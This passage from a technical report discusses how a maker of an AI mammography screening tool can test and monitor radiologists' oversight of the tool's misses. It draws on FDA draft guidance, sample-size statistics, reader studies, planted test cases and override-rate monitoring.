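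Appendix D of the FDA's 2025 draft on AI-enabled devices covers usability evaluations that support a risk control when the manufacturer does not have to submit a full validation report. Such an evaluation should demonstrate that the user "can both find and apply the information" in the actual context of clinical decision-making. Suppose the screening tool's instructions state that it misses more cancers in dense tissue. Readers who can point to that sentence have found the information, but only a test with images can show whether they apply it by searching dense, unmarked images more carefully.

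The FDA's reason is that users may be unable to check a complex model's output themselves. It expects more difficulty when users have little training in interpreting such outputs, decisions are urgent, or updates keep changing the model. For complex devices with several risk controls in sequence, it suggests a clinical feasibility study that records how users interpret the outputs and what they do next. The appendix also covers harm that is less than serious, so the company might have to test how readers respond to false marks as well as to missed cancers.

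### Choosing the wrong outputs

To find out how readers respond to the tool's errors, the company has to show them some. The easiest way is to delete the tool's marks on cancers it found, but this can give a badly misleading result.

In the earlier figures, readers working alone missed 6% of easy cancers and 60% of hard ones. The tool marked 49 easy cancers and 5 hard ones. If the company deleted the marks from a random selection of these, and readers searched as well as they do without the tool, they would catch about 89%, which exceeds the target of five in six. But readers would catch only 49% of the cancers the tool really misses, because most of those are hard. The company should therefore use images on which the released version really failed, even though it may need archives from many clinics to collect enough of them.

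Leaving out difficult images creates a similar problem. The FDA warns in its draft that software that rejects low-quality images may also be rejecting difficult cases, which makes the device look more accurate. The agency suggests recalculating the results as if the device had failed on every rejected case. The screening company should also include those images in its test of readers, because readers will still have to interpret them in the clinic.

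### What 15 participants can show

Suppose each of 15 readers sees one cancer that the tool left unmarked. If a share p of all readers would make a particular error, the chance that the test reveals it at least once is 1 − (1 − p)^15.

| Share of readers who make the error | Chance of seeing it at least once |
|---|---|
| 2% | 26% |
| 5% | 54% |
| 10% | 79% |
| 20% | 96% |

A test without errors also leaves much uncertainty. If all 15 readers succeed, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the error rate is 18%, the solution of (1 − p)^15 = 0.05. At that error rate, all 15 would still succeed 5% of the time. The company's target allows readers to miss one cancer in six, or about 17%, so even a perfect result from 15 readers would not quite demonstrate that they meet the target.

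Seventeen readers would be enough if none of them missed the cancer. But if the true catch rate were 90%, comfortably above the target, all 17 would catch it only about 17% of the time. With 100 independent readings, the company could allow up to 10 misses, and readers with that 90% catch rate would pass 58% of the time. To be reasonably sure of passing, the company would need several hundred readings. The website of the National Academies, a US scientific advisory body, has slides on the FDA's rationale for the number 15 with a similar estimate, that statistically powered studies would need hundreds or thousands of participants.

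The number 15 comes from research on a different kind of problem, software usability. In 2003, Faulkner studied 60 people using one program and drew repeated samples from them. Samples of 15 found 97% of the known usability problems on average, and never less than 90%. The FDA acknowledges that formulas for sample size rest on unrealistic assumptions, such as every participant being equally likely to encounter a problem. Borsci argues that no number fixed in advance can guarantee a reliable assessment, and proposes a procedure for deciding when to stop testing.

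These objections matter less if the company uses the test as the FDA intends, to find design flaws and their causes rather than to measure error rates. If two of 15 readers mistake a failed analysis for a blank result, the company should redesign the message whether the true error rate is 2% or 40%, both of which are compatible with two errors in 15. It should not enter 2/15 in its fault tree as an error rate. Entering 0/15 after a test with no errors would be worse, because the fault tree would then assign zero probability to the tool and the reader both missing the cancer.

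### Reader studies

To estimate how often oversight fails, the company needs a reader study, in which a group of radiologists read the same large set of images with and without the tool. The FDA's draft recommends evaluating both the model's standalone performance and that of the "human-AI team" in some cases. The company should report the share of the tool's misses that readers also miss separately from the share of its correct marks that they dismiss, since an average score would combine the two kinds of error.

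If 20 readers each examine the same 30 cancers that the tool missed, the study has 600 readings but far fewer than 600 independent trials, because a faint tumour is difficult for all 20 readers and a hurried reader may rush through all 30 images. The FDA warns that failing to account for repeated observations of the same patient can make confidence intervals too narrow. Adding 20 readers would not help much if the study still had only 30 cancers.

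The FDA also recommends setting the study protocol and analysis plan in advance, and keeping the experts who establish the true diagnosis unaware of the device's result. An expert who knew the device had not marked an image might be less likely to call a faint density cancer, and the study would then undercount the cancers the device missed.

### Three missed cancers a year

A radiologist who reads 5,000 screens a year will encounter about three cancers that the tool misses. At a minute per screen, that is one every 28 hours of reading. In a test with five an hour, these cancers appear about 140 times as often, and the readers know that someone is watching. Readers who do badly in the test will probably do badly in the clinic, but a good result could overstate how well they will check the tool there.

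A longer test is impractical because a reader would have to work for five years to encounter 15 of the tool's misses at the natural rate. The interval that the FDA recommends after training gives participants time to forget what they learned, but it doesn't let their trust in the tool grow because they don't use the tool during that time.

The company can reduce the problem by starting each session with a long run of correct outputs. It can also test the same readers when they first get the tool and again after a year, using different images of similar difficulty. Comparing new users with experienced users would be quicker, but any difference between the groups might reflect skill rather than time with the tool.

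### Testing the controls

The manufacturer can use the same kind of study to compare readers with and without a risk control. For errors on critical tasks, the FDA does not accept a promise of more training or a revised instruction without data showing that the change works. The evidence is uneven for the controls that manufacturers are most likely to consider.

Hiding the output until the reader has recorded a finding keeps it from influencing the first search, but the reader may still defer to it afterward. In the dermatology experiment, physicians who had already answered still abandoned 17 of their 48 correct answers when the model was wrong. The experiment had no group that saw the model's answer first, so it can't show whether the order helped. If recording a finding takes ten seconds, this step adds about 28 hours to every 10,000 screens. It also gives the company a record of what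 each reader thought before seeing the output, which can help distinguish a reader who dropped a correct suspicion from one who never had it.

Showing the tool's uncertainty takes less time. Scores were better with the traffic lights described earlier, but the trial used planted errors. The FDA's draft also warns that badly designed explanations and visualisations can significantly mislead users. Suppose the screening tool labels 500 of its unmarked images "uncertain", and these include three of the six cancers it missed. Readers used to find half of all the missed cancers. Now they find two of the three in the labelled images but stop searching the unlabelled ones, so they find two in total instead of three. A test that contained only labelled images would show detection rising from 50% to 67%, so the company also has to test readers on images where the tool is confident but wrong.

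Planted test cases are old images with a known diagnosis that the clinic mixes into the daily list. Airport security services do the same with software that inserts pictures of weapons into luggage x-rays. One planted case in 200 screens would give each reader 25 a year, which would take about 25 minutes to read. These cases measure attention and may also improve it, because readers learn of their misses at once instead of two years later. But a reader may recognise planted cases, for instance because they lack earlier scans, and search only those carefully. The software must also remove each planted case before it can affect a real patient's record. Success at airports does not show that the method works in mammography, so the company would need to check whether readers also find more of the tool's real misses.

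The flight-simulation experiments support limits on workload. In the study of tumour-cell estimates, however, time pressure made readers less accurate but no more reliant on the model's advice, so slower reading might help them see more without making them defer less. Slower reading is also expensive for the hospital, since an extra 20 seconds on each unmarked image adds 52 hours per 10,000 screens. The company can test readers at several speeds and state the fastest at which they met the target.

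Manufacturers often favor training, but its effect depends on its content. Physicians in the Pakistan trial still followed planted errors after 20 hours of training. In the simulated plant studied by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, participants who had experienced failures of the decision aid during training checked its later advice more thoroughly, though still incompletely. For the screening tool, this suggests letting trainees miss some of the tool's real errors and then showing them what they missed. The effect may fade, so the company should test trainees again after some months.

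Recording first findings and planting test cases seem the best choices for the screening tool because they keep producing data after the tool goes on sale. The evidence that they improve detection is no stronger than the evidence for the other controls.

### Agreement rates after release

The easiest thing to monitor in a working clinic is how often readers override the tool. This rate depends on three unknown quantities:

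override rate = e × c + (1 − e) × w

Here e is the share of outputs that are wrong, c is the share of wrong outputs that the reader overrides, and w is the share of correct outputs that the reader overrides. A low override rate can mean that the tool is rarely wrong or that the reader rarely overrides its errors. The table compares two clinics with different versions of the tool. For simplicity, w is zero at both.

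| | Clinic A | Clinic B |
|---|---|---|
| Unmarked screens | 9,449 | 9,449 |
| Cancers among them | 1 | 6 |
| Cancers that the reader finds | 1 | 1 |
| Agreement with the tool | 99.99% | 99.99% |
| Women with cancer who get an all-clear | 0 | 5 |

The two clinics have identical agreement rates, even though clinic A has a better tool and an attentive reader, while clinic B's reader misses five of its tool's six errors. Even a perfect reader in clinic B would agree with the tool on 99.94% of unmarked screens. Readers also recall some healthy women whose images have no marks, and these overrides would easily hide the small difference in agreement rate between a perfect reader and one who misses most of the tool's errors.

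Agreement is more informative on marked images, because the company knows that about nine in ten marks are false. A reader who accepts nearly all the marks is probably not judging them. But it is hard to distinguish a reader who dismisses nearly all of them from a careful reader, who would dismiss about 90%.

### Reading times and audits

A very short reading time can show that nobody could have searched the image properly. If the typical time on unmarked images falls from 40 seconds to 5 over six months, the company has good reason to investigate. A normal time is weaker evidence that the reader did search properly, especially if readers know the clinic is timing them and leave images open. An insulin pump's manufacturer can also record how long the wearer takes to respond to an alarm.

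An audit of agreed cases is a check for errors that the tool and the reader both made. A second radiologist, who doesn't know either result, rereads images that the tool left unmarked and the reader cleared. Such errors are rare. If the reader finds half of the tool's misses, about three cancers remain among more than 9,400 cleared screens. A random audit of 500 screens would take over eight hours and have only a 15% chance of including any of them.

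The company can make the audit more likely to include a missed cancer by choosing the 500 unmarked images that the tool scored as most suspicious. If these contained half of the remaining cancers, the audit would include one or two. But it would miss the cancers that the tool confidently scored as normal. To find those, the clinic has to wait until a woman develops symptoms or attends her next screening. When such a cancer is found, reviewers should see the old mammogram mixed with images of healthy women, because a tumour can look obvious to someone who knows it is there. The stored record of the output should include the tool's version and threshold.

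### Updating the risk file

Planted cases give results much sooner. A reader who finds 15 of 25 in a year has a catch rate of 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 39% to 79%, which is too wide to judge one person. The company can pool results from several readers.

Suppose the risk file assumes that readers miss half of the tool's misses and dismiss 3% of its correct marks, which leaves 4.62 missed cancers in 10,000 screens. In the first year, ten readers miss 175 of 250 planted cases, or 70%. With different images throughout, the interval is roughly 64% to 76%, well above the assumed 50%. The company should then revise its estimate:

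6 × 0.70 + 54 × 0.03 = 5.82 missed cancers

The tool alone would miss 6, so the readers would add almost no protection against missed cancers. The company has to decide whether the risk is still acceptable and find out why readers miss so many. If their first findings often include the tumour, they are deferring to the tool, and a new display might help. If their first findings rarely include it, the company should look at search time, workload and the difficulty of the images. It should decide in advance what result will prompt this review, because a company already selling a product has an incentive to explain away a year of poor results.

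Each new version of the model requires a new set of planted cases, since it may mark cancers that the old version missed and miss some that the old version marked. The manufacturer should keep the results even if the marketing submission needs only a short summary, as it did for the lesion detector discussed at the FDA town hall. Lenz (2026) notes in *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information* that reviewers may request test results a company chose not to submit, and that inspectors may now examine human factors records more closely.
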